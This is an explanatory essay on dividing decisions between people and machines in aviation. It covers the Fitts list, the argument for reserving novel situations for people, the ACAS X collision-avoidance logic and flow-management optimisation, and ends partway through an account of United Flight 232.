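# Machine computation and human creativity in aviation: which decisions people should keep

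## Who decides what in aviation, and the argument for dividing the work

Four groups of people make most of the decisions behind an airline flight, and computers help all of them. Traffic flow managers match the number of flights to the room available at airports and in the air. Dispatchers plan individual flights for an airline and follow their progress. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and pilots fly them. Engineers have been handing parts of this work to machines since the first autopilots, and each time somebody has had to choose which parts. Researchers call this choice function allocation, because it assigns each function to people, machines or both. A function is a piece of work the aviation system must get done, such as keeping two aircraft apart, whoever or whatever does it.

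For more than seventy years, people have argued about function allocation on the grounds that machines calculate better than people do, while people cope better with events nobody prepared for. They conclude that machines should do the calculating and people should stay in charge wherever the unexpected may turn up. This argument rests on four separate premises, any one of which could be false while the others are true. What the premises mean in practice depends on who makes which decision today and how much time that person has.

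### From months ahead to the last seconds

Flow managers have the most time. In Europe, some work at the operations centre of EUROCONTROL, the agency that manages traffic flow across 43 states, and others at "flow management positions" inside national control centres. EUROCONTROL's manual on air traffic flow and capacity management, the *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025), divides their planning into phases. Until seven days before the flights, staff look for events that will crowd the sky, such as air shows, major sports events and military exercises. This work sometimes starts more than a year ahead, according to LibreTexts' *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM)*, a textbook chapter. In the last six days before the flights, they compare expected traffic with expected capacity and publish a plan for the day. On the day, they amend the plan when storms build, equipment fails or a control centre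 runs short of staff.

When too many flights are heading for the same airspace, flow managers first try to find more capacity, for instance by splitting a sector (a block of airspace under one controller or a small team) so that two teams share its traffic. They can also send flights around the crowded area or at other heights. If that is not enough, they hold aircraft on the ground by giving each one a departure slot, an assigned take-off time. One software system compares traffic with capacity on the day, another does the same for up to six days ahead, and a simulator lets staff test a measure before they impose it. People decide whether to impose it, and EUROCONTROL expects local and central staff to make that decision together with airlines and airports. If they cannot agree, local staff decide for their own airspace, while central operations staff remain responsible for measures that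 affect several centres.

In the hours before departure, the decisions concern a single flight. For domestic airline flights in the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the dispatcher and the captain jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight. The dispatcher then monitors its progress, gives the crew any information they need for safety, and must cancel or replan the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain believes it cannot continue safely. Only the captain has control of the aircraft itself, according to AirlineGeeks' *Airline Dispatchers* (2025).

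Once an aircraft is moving, controllers and pilots usually have minutes to decide. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control. Its *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* gives controllers two duties that come before all others. They must keep aircraft at least a prescribed distance apart, which is called separation, and warn pilots when an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground or to another aircraft. Controllers keep aircraft apart by assigning headings, heights and speeds. Pilots must comply promptly, but they must also question an instruction that seems wrong and ask for another if it seems unsafe. The FAA deliberately makes the responsibilities of pilots and controllers overlap so that one person may catch what the other has missed.

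Under *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* in the eCFR, the online edition of the same federal code, the captain is the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency, the captain may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, and the regulator may ask for a written report afterwards.

Pilots fly with the help of two automated systems. An autopilot moves the controls to hold the heading, height or speed that the crew has selected. A flight management system stores the whole route, calculates the path along it and can steer the aircraft through the autopilot. Both have been in cockpits for many years. Air traffic controllers had nothing comparable when Sheridan (2014) surveyed the field in *Automation as alien*. They were only beginning to get tools that propose solutions for them to accept or reject.

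The most urgent decisions must be made in seconds. Two airliners approaching head-on at 480 knots each would close the five nautical miles that US controllers normally keep between aircraft at cruising height in about 19 seconds. To help prevent such collisions, about 30,000 aircraft worldwide carry TCAS II, a collision avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. Suchy (2024) describes how it works in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial*. The unit on board queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how soon each will reach its closest point. With 20 to 48 seconds left, depending mainly on altitude, a recorded voice announces traffic and the crew starts looking for it, but they must not manoeuvre yet. With 15 to 35 seconds left, the unit issues an instruction, such as to climb or descend, and coordinates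 it by data link with the unit in the other aircraft so that the two do not both climb.

The pilot has five seconds to react to the instruction and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Most instructions are mild. In US monitoring, about 55% only required the crew to keep their current vertical speed. The controller does not learn of the instruction until the pilot reports it, and must then stop giving that aircraft instructions. For about half a minute, authority, the power to make a decision take effect and to overrule others, moves from the controller to a computer in the aircraft, although the pilot still operates the controls.

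### The 1951 Fitts report

In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning a new national system of navigation and traffic control, paid for a study of the human role in it. Ten psychologists spent the summer visiting control centres and questioning controllers and pilots. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, described four possible ways to divide the work between people and machines. In the first, machines might do everything. In the second, they might do everything while people watched, ready to step in. In the third, machines might do most of the work and leave people a few critical tasks that require reasoning and judgment. In the fourth, people might continue to do most of the critical tasks, with better displays, radios and computers to help them.

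To choose among these, the group asked what people and machines each do better. It answered with eleven statements, six favouring people and five favouring machines. The right-hand column gives reasons or examples from the report.

| Who appears to do better | Ability | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting small amounts of light or sound | On a dark night the eye can pick out a match flaring 15 miles away |
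| People | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Drivers recognise their own car from any angle, in any light, dusty or clean |
| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | A machine tries only the kinds of solution its designer planned for |
| People | Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Facts learned years ago come back when a situation calls for them |
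| People | Reasoning inductively | Scientists form new principles out of masses of observations |
| People | Exercising judgment | An experienced controller can handle an emergency unlike any earlier one |
| Machines | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Disoriented pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin levelling an aircraft on instruments |
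| Machines | Performing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines make fewer errors and do not get bored |
| Machines | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely | People have trouble clearing old data out of short-term memory |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including computation | A machine can work through every deduction from a set of postulates, once people have built the postulates in |
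| Machines | Doing many different things at once | A person can attend properly to only one problem at a time |

Fitts and the other psychologists hedged the list heavily. Each statement concerns "present-day machines", and they warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They admitted that some of their general answers were little better than informed opinion. The first step in their proposed research programme was to find out, by experiment and from operating records, what people and machines can each do. They also noted that cost, training and the fading of rarely used skills would affect the choice between people and machines, but they did not address those matters.

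Fitts and colleagues were also wary of a future in which people only monitor machines. A controller cannot make sensible decisions in an emergency without having followed the traffic in the minutes before it, and people with little to do grow inattentive. They preferred to have machines check people, for example with equipment that would make it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They also wanted each decision made by the person closest to the information it depends on. The pilot knows about ice on the wings and fuel in the tanks, and the controller knows about the rest of the traffic.

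Researchers have attacked and defended the Fitts list ever since, and Sheridan called it "well out of date". But almost every study of function allocation still began with the list sixty years after it appeared, according to *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011).

### The argument in four premises

A list of abilities can guide the division of work only when combined with a rule. De Winter and Dodou state the literal rule, which is to automate the functions that machines perform better and assign the others to the human operator. We can call this the comparison rule. The argument for leaving unexpected events to people applies it as follows.

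1. Machines outperform people at large, well-specified computation.
2. People outperform machines in situations that nobody prepared for.
3. Each function should go to whichever of the two performs it better.
4. We can tell in advance which functions will meet novel situations.

Therefore people should keep control of those functions.

A novel situation here is one for which nobody has prepared a procedure, training or a programmed response. To keep control, a person needs the authority, information, time and skill to change what happens; being present is not enough. The argument is only about performance. Passengers might want a captain on board so that somebody answers for the flight, even if a machine flew better, but that would be a different argument with its own premises.

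Working out departure slots for thousands of flights means calculating by fixed rules. Machines are better at computation, so under the comparison rule, software should do it. Separating aircraft near a line of thunderstorms can require more than calculation. Several pilots may ask to leave their routes at once while one of them is low on fuel, and that combination may match no procedure. If people do handle such combinations better, and if we know beforehand that whoever is separating the traffic will have to deal with them, then a controller should keep that function all day, including the quiet hours when a computer might do it just as well.

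The claim that people handle situations nobody has prepared for better than machines do is an old one in air traffic control. Fitts and colleagues thought that good judgment in an emergency draws on experiences that are similar but not identical, and that nobody had yet built this ability into a machine. They added that automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely when a disaster overloaded them, and that people who knew the business believed human operators would have got at least some calls through. But they doubted whether one could generalise from this.

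Nearly half a century later, the research council that had sponsored their work made the claim with more confidence. In the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a panel of experts concluded that controllers with accurate and lasting information in front of them can clearly outperform automation on problems that demand creativity, or knowledge from distantly related fields. Creativity here means producing a response that is both effective and new to whoever produces it. In choosing what to automate, the panel advised compensating for human weaknesses and exploiting human strengths, a milder version of the comparison rule.

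Official rules also leave unforeseen situations to people. The FAA's *Introduction* (2025) to its order on air traffic control requires controllers to use their best judgment in situations the order does not cover. Federal law similarly lets a captain deviate from the flight rules in an emergency. Neither provision involves a comparison with machines, and for most of aviation's history regulators had no alternative to relying on people in these situations.

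The argument depends on a fourth premise, rarely stated, that designers can tell in advance which functions will meet novel situations. Designers settle who does what years before a surprise arrives, so they need to identify those functions beforehand to reserve them for people. The National Research Council panel tried to do this. When a computer hands an aircraft over from one controller to the next, the consequences are easy to predict and the risk is low, but when it sends an instruction to the aircraft itself, the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The panel therefore recommended less automation of decisions where the uncertainty is greater.

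The argument requires only that people sort functions, which is easier than predicting events. The panel's example of an unpredictable event was a construction worker who cut the power supply to New York's approach control facility with a backhoe. The panel thought no analyst would have foreseen this, but the fourth premise requires only that someone knew which functions such an accident would disrupt.

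## What machines do better: calculation over large amounts of data

Few people dispute the first premise, that machines outperform people at large, well-specified computation. The premise concerns only computational efficiency, which is how much well-specified calculation a system completes for a given time and cost, but it is easy to apply it to other abilities by mistake. A calculation is well specified when somebody has already decided what information goes in, what counts as an answer and what makes one answer better than another.

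Speed of reaction and consistency are separate abilities from calculation. The arithmetic for levelling a dropping wing is trivial, but an autopilot does it sooner than a pilot would because a pilot's nerves and muscles take time to respond. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) puts that delay at about half a second. Cummings also points out that people find it very hard to hold their attention on a task for more than 20 to 30 minutes. A computer runs its program the same way in the tenth hour as in the first, including any errors the program contains.

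A calculation's accuracy depends on its data. Equipment standards require 99.7% of altimeter errors to stay within 135 feet at sea level and 285 feet at about 40,000 feet, according to *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), a simulation study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Faster arithmetic does not reduce those errors. Evidence that machines calculate more efficiently also does not show that they decide better, because even a fast, consistent and accurate calculation can lead to a bad decision if somebody has told the computer to minimise the wrong thing.

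### Checking every pair of aircraft

Keeping aircraft apart starts with identifying which of them are going to come too close to each other, and any two might. Among n aircraft there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each aircraft can pair with n − 1 others and halving the product avoids counting every pair twice. Fifteen aircraft form 105 pairs, and 5,000 aircraft form 12,497,500, so about 333 times as many aircraft form about 119,000 times as many pairs.

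Checking even 105 pairs one by one would take a controller too long. At two seconds a pair, a single round would take three and a half minutes, in which an airliner at 480 knots covers 28 nautical miles. Controllers cope by first making the problem smaller, mainly by dividing the airspace into sectors. If 5,000 aircraft were spread evenly over sectors of 15, there would be about 35,000 pairs inside the sectors, or 0.3% of the original total. Neighbouring controllers still have to coordinate pairs on either side of a boundary. In busy airspace, controllers also divide the work within a sector. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) describes one controller who watches the radar and handles the immediate traffic, and another who manages the data and plans further ahead.

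The layout of the airspace rules out more pairs. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. A controller can therefore dismiss most head-on pairs without calculating anything. Many of the remaining pairs fall into patterns that a trained controller recognizes at once, such as two routes that cross or a slow aircraft ahead of faster ones. Where routes cross, the controller can watch the crossing point and ignore most of the pairs.

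A computer can check every pair of aircraft. At a millionth of a second per pair, 12.5 million pairs take 12.5 seconds. Programmers can shorten this by pruning, or discarding pairs that are too far apart to matter. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 480 knots each close 16 nautical miles a minute, or 160 in ten minutes. A pair more than 165 miles apart therefore cannot come within five miles of each other in the next ten minutes. To avoid measuring every distance, the program sorts the aircraft into squares 165 miles wide and compares each aircraft only with those in its own square and the eight squares around it.

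This pruning never discards a dangerous pair as long as no aircraft exceeds 480 knots over the ground. Controllers' shortcuts offer no such guarantee, because controllers are most likely to overlook a pair that fits no familiar pattern. The first premise clearly holds for this task, although finding a conflict does not determine which aircraft should turn.

### How ACAS X chooses an instruction

Deciding what to do about a pair of aircraft is harder than finding the pair, because the other aircraft may level off or start to climb, and the pilot may react late. ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems whose development the FAA has supported since about 2010, accounts for these possibilities by calculating nearly everything in advance. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, is the intended successor to TCAS II.

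TCAS II follows rules that engineers built up by hand over many years. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, and if the aircraft will soon pass too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the mildest instruction in that direction that gives enough. Many other rules handle poor data and unexpected pilot responses. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010) reports that by then nobody could explain why some of the rules were there.

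The designers of ACAS X replaced the rules with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices whose results depend partly on chance. Such a model has four parts. The first is a list of states, each of which describes the encounter at one moment. For climb and descend instructions, Katz and colleagues list five variables: the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the two lose horizontal separation, and the previous instruction. The designers allow each measured quantity only a limited set of values, so the states form a grid.

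Every extra variable multiplies the number of states, so the designers compressed all the horizontal geometry into a single time variable. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, estimated that an adequate model might need as many as 10 million states. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, needs seven variables to choose among turns, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026).

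The second ingredient is the set of actions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible instructions, plus "clear of conflict", which requires nothing of the pilot. The third is the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates at random, usually only a little, and the pilot has the same chance of starting to respond each second.

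The final element is a set of penalties. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, carries a large penalty. Issuing an instruction carries a small one, as does strengthening or reversing it. Without these small penalties, the best policy would be to tell pilots to climb or dive at the slightest doubt, and they would soon stop trusting the system.

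The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the four together:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s, and C(s, a) is the immediate cost. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′, and V(s′) is the expected cost from s′ onward if every later choice is the best available. The sum runs over all possible next states. The best action in a state is the one with the lowest Q, and that lowest Q is the state's V.

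In this equation, the cost of each state depends on the costs of later states, so dynamic programming starts at the end. When the aircraft meet, they either collide or do not, so the costs at that moment are known. The computer uses these to calculate the costs one step earlier, then two steps earlier, and so on.

A simplified version with two ten-second steps shows the arithmetic. One aircraft stays at a constant height and the other carries the system. Heights are divided into levels 250 feet apart. Without an instruction, the equipped aircraft stays on its level with probability 0.8 and drifts one level up or one level down with probability 0.1 each. Told to climb, it gains one level with probability 0.8, two with probability 0.1 and none with probability 0.1, because the pilot may be slow. The penalty is 1,000 if the aircraft are on the same level when they meet, and 1 for each step with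 an instruction. Descending is the mirror image of climbing, so the table omits it.

| Time until the aircraft meet | Levels above the other aircraft | Expected cost without an instruction | Expected cost of "climb" | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0 | 800 | 101 | Climb |
| 10 seconds | 1 | 100 | 1 | Climb |
| 10 seconds | 2 | 0 | 1 | No instruction |
| 20 seconds | 0 | 81 | 11.9 | Climb |
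| 20 seconds | 1 | 10.9 | 1.1 | Climb |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | No instruction |

With ten seconds left and both aircraft on the same level, doing nothing carries an 80% chance of a collision, which has a cost of 1,000, so the expected cost is 800. An instruction to climb has a cost of 1 and leaves a 10% chance of collision, for an expected cost of 1 + 100, or 101. The 20-second rows are calculated from these 10-second results. With 20 seconds left and one aircraft a level above the other, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.1 × 101 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 10.9.

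The last row shows what the method gains by working backwards. With no instruction, an aircraft two levels up has a 1% chance of drifting down twice, which gives an expected penalty of 10. Someone who had to decide now, with no later chance to act, would choose an immediate climb, which has a penalty of 1. But the calculation includes the option of issuing the instruction ten seconds later if the aircraft drifts down, so waiting has an expected penalty of only 0.1. The full-scale logic also delays some alerts. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it can be best to wait and see which one ends up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked for years on TCAS, which has no such delay.

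The full model took about ten minutes to solve on one thread of a desktop computer, and the resulting table was 300 megabytes. The possible trajectories outnumber the particles in the universe, but the backward method doesn't have to list them. A person working out one state a minute, without stopping, would need 19 years for 10 million states.

The unit on board can react quickly because it does little calculation in flight; another computer did most of the calculation long before take-off. Once a second, the unit uses its sensor readings to estimate which states the aircraft might be in and how likely each one is. It looks up the costs of every action in those states, interpolates between grid points, averages the costs by probability and picks the action with the lowest average cost. Suppose that in the toy example, with 20 seconds left, the equipped aircraft is two levels up with probability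 0.7 and one level up with probability 0.3. Doing nothing then costs 3.34 on average and climbing costs 1.03, so the unit instructs the pilot to climb. If it considered only the more likely state, it would give no instruction. The unit also adds some costs during the flight, for example to rule out descents close to the ground.

### Whether more calculation gave better decisions

TCAS II, the predecessor of ACAS X, cuts the risk of a mid-air collision to about 1/8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and to about 1/62 if both have it and both pilots respond, according to simulations that Katz and colleagues cite. In Kochenderfer and colleagues' simulations, an early prototype of ACAS X cut the remaining risk by 47% and issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS II. A later development version did about as well. In three sets of simulated encounters reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the largest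 with 75 million, near mid-air collisions were 17% to 54% less likely with it than with TCAS II. In a separate set, it issued 52% fewer alerts.

European tests gave the same result. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) covers simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, or roughly 400 years of the world's present jet traffic. ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS II when all pilots obeyed and about 47% safer when one did not, and it issued about 60% fewer instructions. TCAS II did better in some cases, such as when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and met between 5,000 and 13,500 feet.

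All these studies compare one machine with another, so they do not show that a machine avoids collisions better than a pilot or controller. They do link efficient computation to better decisions, since the newer system evaluates far more possible futures than the older one and is both safer and less prone to issuing alerts. European rules now accept either system on large aeroplanes (EUR-Lex), and a US bill would require airliners to upgrade to ACAS Xa (House Transportation Committee, 2026).

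Whether pilots act on the result matters more, though, than better calculation. In nearly 81,000 recorded encounters around 20 large US airports, pilots followed a first instruction to climb or descend only 62% of the time, once researchers had excluded parallel approaches. A worldwide survey of pilots suggested that they failed to follow only about 11% of instructions. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* cites both figures and includes simulations in which pilots ignored 10% of first instructions. Even at that rate, unresponsive pilots added far more risk than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa did.

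### Assigning delays and routes to many flights

An encounter between two aircraft is a small problem that a computer can solve completely. Traffic flow management differs because thousands of flights compete for the same runways and sectors, and moving one changes what is possible for the others. Mathematicians write such problems as integer programmes, in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here each unknown x(f, d) equals 1 if flight f receives delay d, and 0 otherwise.

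The constraints require each flight to receive exactly one delay, so its variables must add up to 1. The number of flights in each sector during each period of, say, 15 minutes must also stay within the sector's capacity. The objective is the quantity to minimize, usually the total cost of the delays. To include reroutes, planners give each flight a variable for every combination of route and delay.

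Suppose each sector has room for one flight per 15-minute period. Flight 1 is scheduled to cross sector A in the first period and sector B in the second. Flight 2 is also scheduled for A in the first period, and flight 3 for B in the second. If planners give flight 1 priority because it filed its plan first, the other two must each wait 15 minutes, for a total delay of 30 minutes. Holding flight 1 on the ground for 15 minutes lets both of the others fly on schedule and halves the total delay. A person can see this at once with three flights, but nobody can with thousands of flights that each cross several sectors.

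The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of flights. If 5,000 flights each have three possible routes and 13 possible delays, a computer can easily store the 195,000 variables needed, one for each combination of flight, route and delay. But each flight has 39 options, so there are 39⁵⁰⁰⁰ complete plans, a number with almost 8,000 digits. Working backwards, as was done for ACAS X, would not help, because each state would have to describe every flight at once.

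Solvers therefore begin with an easier problem in which they may split flights into fractions. Suppose flights 2 and 3 also both need sector C in the third period. Any two of the three flights then conflict somewhere if they have the same delay. The best fractional plan sends half of each flight on time and half 15 minutes late, for a total delay of 22.5 minutes. With whole flights, the three delays must all differ, so the best plan uses delays of 0, 15 and 30 minutes, or 45 in total. The fractional answer is still useful because it proves that no real plan can have a total delay below 22.5 minutes.

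The solver gets from fractions to whole flights by picking a flight that it has split and solving the problem twice, once with that flight on time and once with it held. It then divides each of those problems in the same way. When the fractional answer on one branch is worse than a complete plan the solver has already found, it can drop the rest of that branch. This pruning often removes nearly all the possibilities, but in the worst case it removes very few, and each further yes-or-no choice doubles the work.

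A flow problem becomes hard when flights need several crowded sectors in turn, because those sectors cannot then be scheduled separately. If each flight needed only one crowded sector for one period, even thousands of flights would be easy to schedule, because the fractional problem, which allows flights to be split, would always have a best answer made of whole flights. When there is spare capacity everywhere, the best plan is to let every flight leave on time.

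A solver can be useful before it finishes. If it has found a plan with 1,050 minutes of delay and proved that no plan can have less than 1,000, flow managers know that their plan is within 5% of the best possible. A person working from experience might find an equally good plan but would not know how much better another could be.

### What the designers have to supply

In a finite model that describes the world perfectly, dynamic programming is guaranteed to find the best policy. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* points out that ACAS X does not meet that condition. Real aircraft do not move from grid point to grid point, the model of the pilot is an estimate, and nobody knew beforehand what the costs should be. The designers started with a few costs and added many more after seeing how the system behaved in simulation. According to Katz and colleagues,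 it took 15 months of this tuning to settle on a version of the problem, though the computer could solve any given version in minutes.

Anything left out of the model can degrade the result. The early prototype did better than TCAS II overall, but it issued 38% more alerts when aircraft were approaching parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues traced the extra alerts to the model, which did not include these approaches, so the table could not account for aircraft flying close together on purpose.

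Like TCAS II, ACAS X coordinates its instructions between pairs of aircraft, and this can fail when three aircraft meet, even though every pair is covered. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a computer search for failures in 100 simulated encounters in which three aircraft flew towards the same point. The search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of them. In some, each aircraft received contradictory messages from the other two, and the system told all three to keep the same vertical speed. Such encounters are very rare, and the development team already knew of the problem and was working on it.

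Optimising can even make a system more fragile. In the Dutch simulations, sensor errors degraded the performance of ACAS Xa more than that of TCAS II when aircraft were changing their vertical speed, although ACAS Xa has the more advanced tracking. A small altimeter error could trigger a different series of instructions and shift the aircraft's later positions by hundreds of feet. One possible explanation is that ACAS Xa's table, which was tuned more finely than the cruder rules of TCAS II, fits clean data too closely because its designers did not consistently include sensor errors in the tuning.

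Pair checking and flow planning depend on their inputs in the same way. A program that looks for conflicts along filed routes will check the wrong line if a pilot has turned to avoid a storm and nobody has entered the new route. A flow plan relies on a forecast of how many aircraft each sector can take, and on somebody's judgment of how much a delay matters. In the first example with three flights, holding flight 1 was best because every minute of delay counted the same. If flight 1 is full of connecting passengers and its minutes count three times as much, holding it adds 45 weighted minutes of delay, while holding the other two adds 30. Holding the other two, previously the worst plan, is now the best.

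Cummings calls optimisation programs "notoriously brittle" because they can weigh only the measurable variables their designers considered important, and no designer can list everything that weather alone might do. Cummings also doubts that "optimal" has a fixed meaning when conditions and goals keep changing. Under time pressure, a robust, good-enough plan that is ready now may be more useful than a perfect plan that is ready only after the problem has changed.

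## What counts as a novel situation, and what counts as creativity

The second premise of the argument is that people outperform machines in situations nobody prepared for. To test it, we have to decide which situations those are. Almost everything that happens in aviation is new to some people and familiar to others, and a careless definition can make the premise true automatically, for example by defining "novel" as whatever the computer cannot handle.

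### Novel to whom

Whether a situation is novel depends on who or what is facing it. A pilot in the first month on a new aircraft type may meet a fault they have never seen, even though the handbook's writer considered it carefully and gave it a full page. Conversely, a veteran may recognise a problem that no handbook mentions.

Designers overlook some situations, and their software is then unprepared for them. The early prototype of ACAS X issued extra alerts during parallel approaches, which were routine for pilots but novel for the software. However, the table in ACAS X covers millions of encounter states, most of which no individual pilot will ever experience.

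Machine-learning models complicate this further because they learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so their designers never list the situations one by one. A situation is novel to such a model if nothing in its training data is similar enough for the learned pattern to apply, and it can be hard to tell beforehand what is similar enough.

Whether a situation counts as novel depends on how precisely people describe it. No two flights have exactly the same wind, weight and traffic, so every flight is unprecedented in some detail, but a description as broad as "the aircraft is in trouble and must land" covers most emergencies. It is more useful to call a situation novel when no prepared response would work if the crew applied it. By this test, an unusual combination of wind and weight is not novel if the normal landing technique still works. A loss of both engines at 3,000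 feet is novel if the only checklist is too long to finish before the aircraft reaches the ground.

### Rare events that crews rehearse

A situation can be rare without being novel. Most airline pilots will never lose an engine just after take-off, but they practise for it in simulators. After an Airbus A320 ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, asked American operators of the A320 about such training. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) reports that the operators taught pilots to handle the failure of one engine at low altitude, but the failure of both only at high altitude.

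People could easily foresee that birds might damage both of an aircraft's engines near the ground. US reports of wildlife strikes from 1990 to 2008 include 3,239 turbine-powered aircraft with damage to one engine and 108, nearly six a year, with damage to two. About 92% of strikes happened below 3,000 feet. Damage does not always cause a serious loss of thrust, so these figures overstate how often crews faced what happened over New York. They do show that everyone can be unprepared for a rare event even when it is foreseeable.

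When a crew survives an emergency it has rehearsed, its survival is evidence that the training works, but little evidence for or against the second premise. Programmers can also prepare for rare events, and unlike a pilot's skill, a stored program does not fade if nobody uses it for ten years.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Researchers often describe what people do in these situations using terms set out in 1983 by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial plant operators. He distinguished three kinds of performance. Skill-based performance is smooth, practised action that needs little conscious attention, such as holding the wings level by hand. In rule-based performance, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, such as the checklist for an engine fire.

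Knowledge-based performance begins when no stored rule fits. The person has to use an understanding of how the system works to figure out what state it is in, choose a goal, devise a plan and test it, either mentally or by trying it. Despite the name, pilots need knowledge for the other two kinds of performance as well. Reasoning this way is slow, takes a lot of attention, and goes wrong if the person's picture of the system is wrong.

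The categories describe how a person works on a task, so the same event can call for different kinds of performance from different people. A newcomer may have to puzzle out a fault that an instructor can handle by applying a known rule. One person can also combine all three kinds, for example by flying by hand while reading a checklist and wondering whether it applies. Labeling a whole emergency "knowledge-based" would therefore wrongly credit the crew with reasoning from first principles throughout.

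Such reasoning does not have to be creative either. It may lead to a standard answer the pilot had forgotten, or to no answer at all.

### Creativity and its neighbours

A creative response has to be new as well as effective. The philosopher Margaret Boden separates two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it first, and historically creative if nobody has ever had it before. It makes no difference to passengers whether a pilot in trouble invents a trick or rediscovers one that is forty years old, because it works equally well.

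A pilot who remembers the trick from an accident report has not been creative in either sense, but the trick works just as well. Safety requires an effective response, and people need creativity only when they cannot find an existing one. Likewise, software that retrieves the right precedent might save an aircraft without creating anything.

An effective response is harder to define. Judging by the outcome alone would make creativity partly a matter of luck, since a good idea can fail in a gust of wind and a poor one can succeed. A fairer test is whether the response offered a better chance of success than the alternatives available at the time. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA memorandum (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), criticises existing classifications of pilots' and controllers' behaviour for confusing good behaviour with good results.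 The same confusion can distort the evidence on creativity if people remember successful improvisation as brilliance and classify failed improvisation as pilot error.

When people talk about creativity in the cockpit, they often mean judgement or improvisation. Judgement means choosing among known options when no rule settles the choice. A captain who must pick between two imperfect airports needs judgement but does not have to come up with a new option. Improvisation means working out what to do while already doing it. A pilot can improvise entirely with familiar actions, as a jazz musician can with familiar phrases. The Fitts list of 1951 included judgement and improvisation as separate entries.

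The last of these is adaptation, in which someone keeps the purpose of a known rule but changes a detail to suit the circumstances. Pilots do this constantly. In flight data, Holbrook's team found a crew that selected a new speed early to avoid arriving too fast at 1,000 feet. The pilots and controllers the team interviewed saw such adjustments as part of the job, which was one reason they seldom reported them. If we counted every such adjustment as creative, the second premise would be about ordinary competence rather than unforeseen situations.

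Three famous flights show why these distinctions matter. The crews faced different kinds of novelty and responded differently, yet people cite all three flights as proof that human pilots are irreplaceable.

### United 232: steering with the engines

On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 with 296 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet when the fan disk of its tail engine broke apart. Debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which power the control surfaces on the wings and tail. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the aircraft entered a descending right turn and did not respond to the controls. The captain reduced thrust on the left engine, and the aircraft began to roll back towards level.

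Uneven thrust swings the nose towards the side with less power. On an airliner with swept wings, the swing also makes the aircraft bank, and the bank makes it turn. The crew could therefore steer, though slowly and crudely, by adjusting the two remaining engines separately.

Height was harder to control. An aircraft whose tail surfaces are stuck has one speed at which lift balances weight. If it flies slower than that, it sinks and picks up speed, usually too much, so it climbs and slows again. Engineers call this cycle a phugoid. Each cycle takes about a minute in a large jet, and pilots with working controls suppress it without noticing. This crew had to suppress it with small, well-timed changes of thrust, while also using uneven thrust to counter a constant pull to the right. A thrust change could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, so the crew could not fully correct any error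 that appeared in the last half-minute before landing.

A United DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger offered to help. The captain gave the instructor the throttles so that the captain and first officer could work the other controls. The aircraft reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed. It touched down at the start of a runway, but its speed had averaged 215 knots over the last 20 seconds and its right wing had dropped. It broke up and burned. The crash killed 111 people, and another passenger died a month later, but 184 survived.

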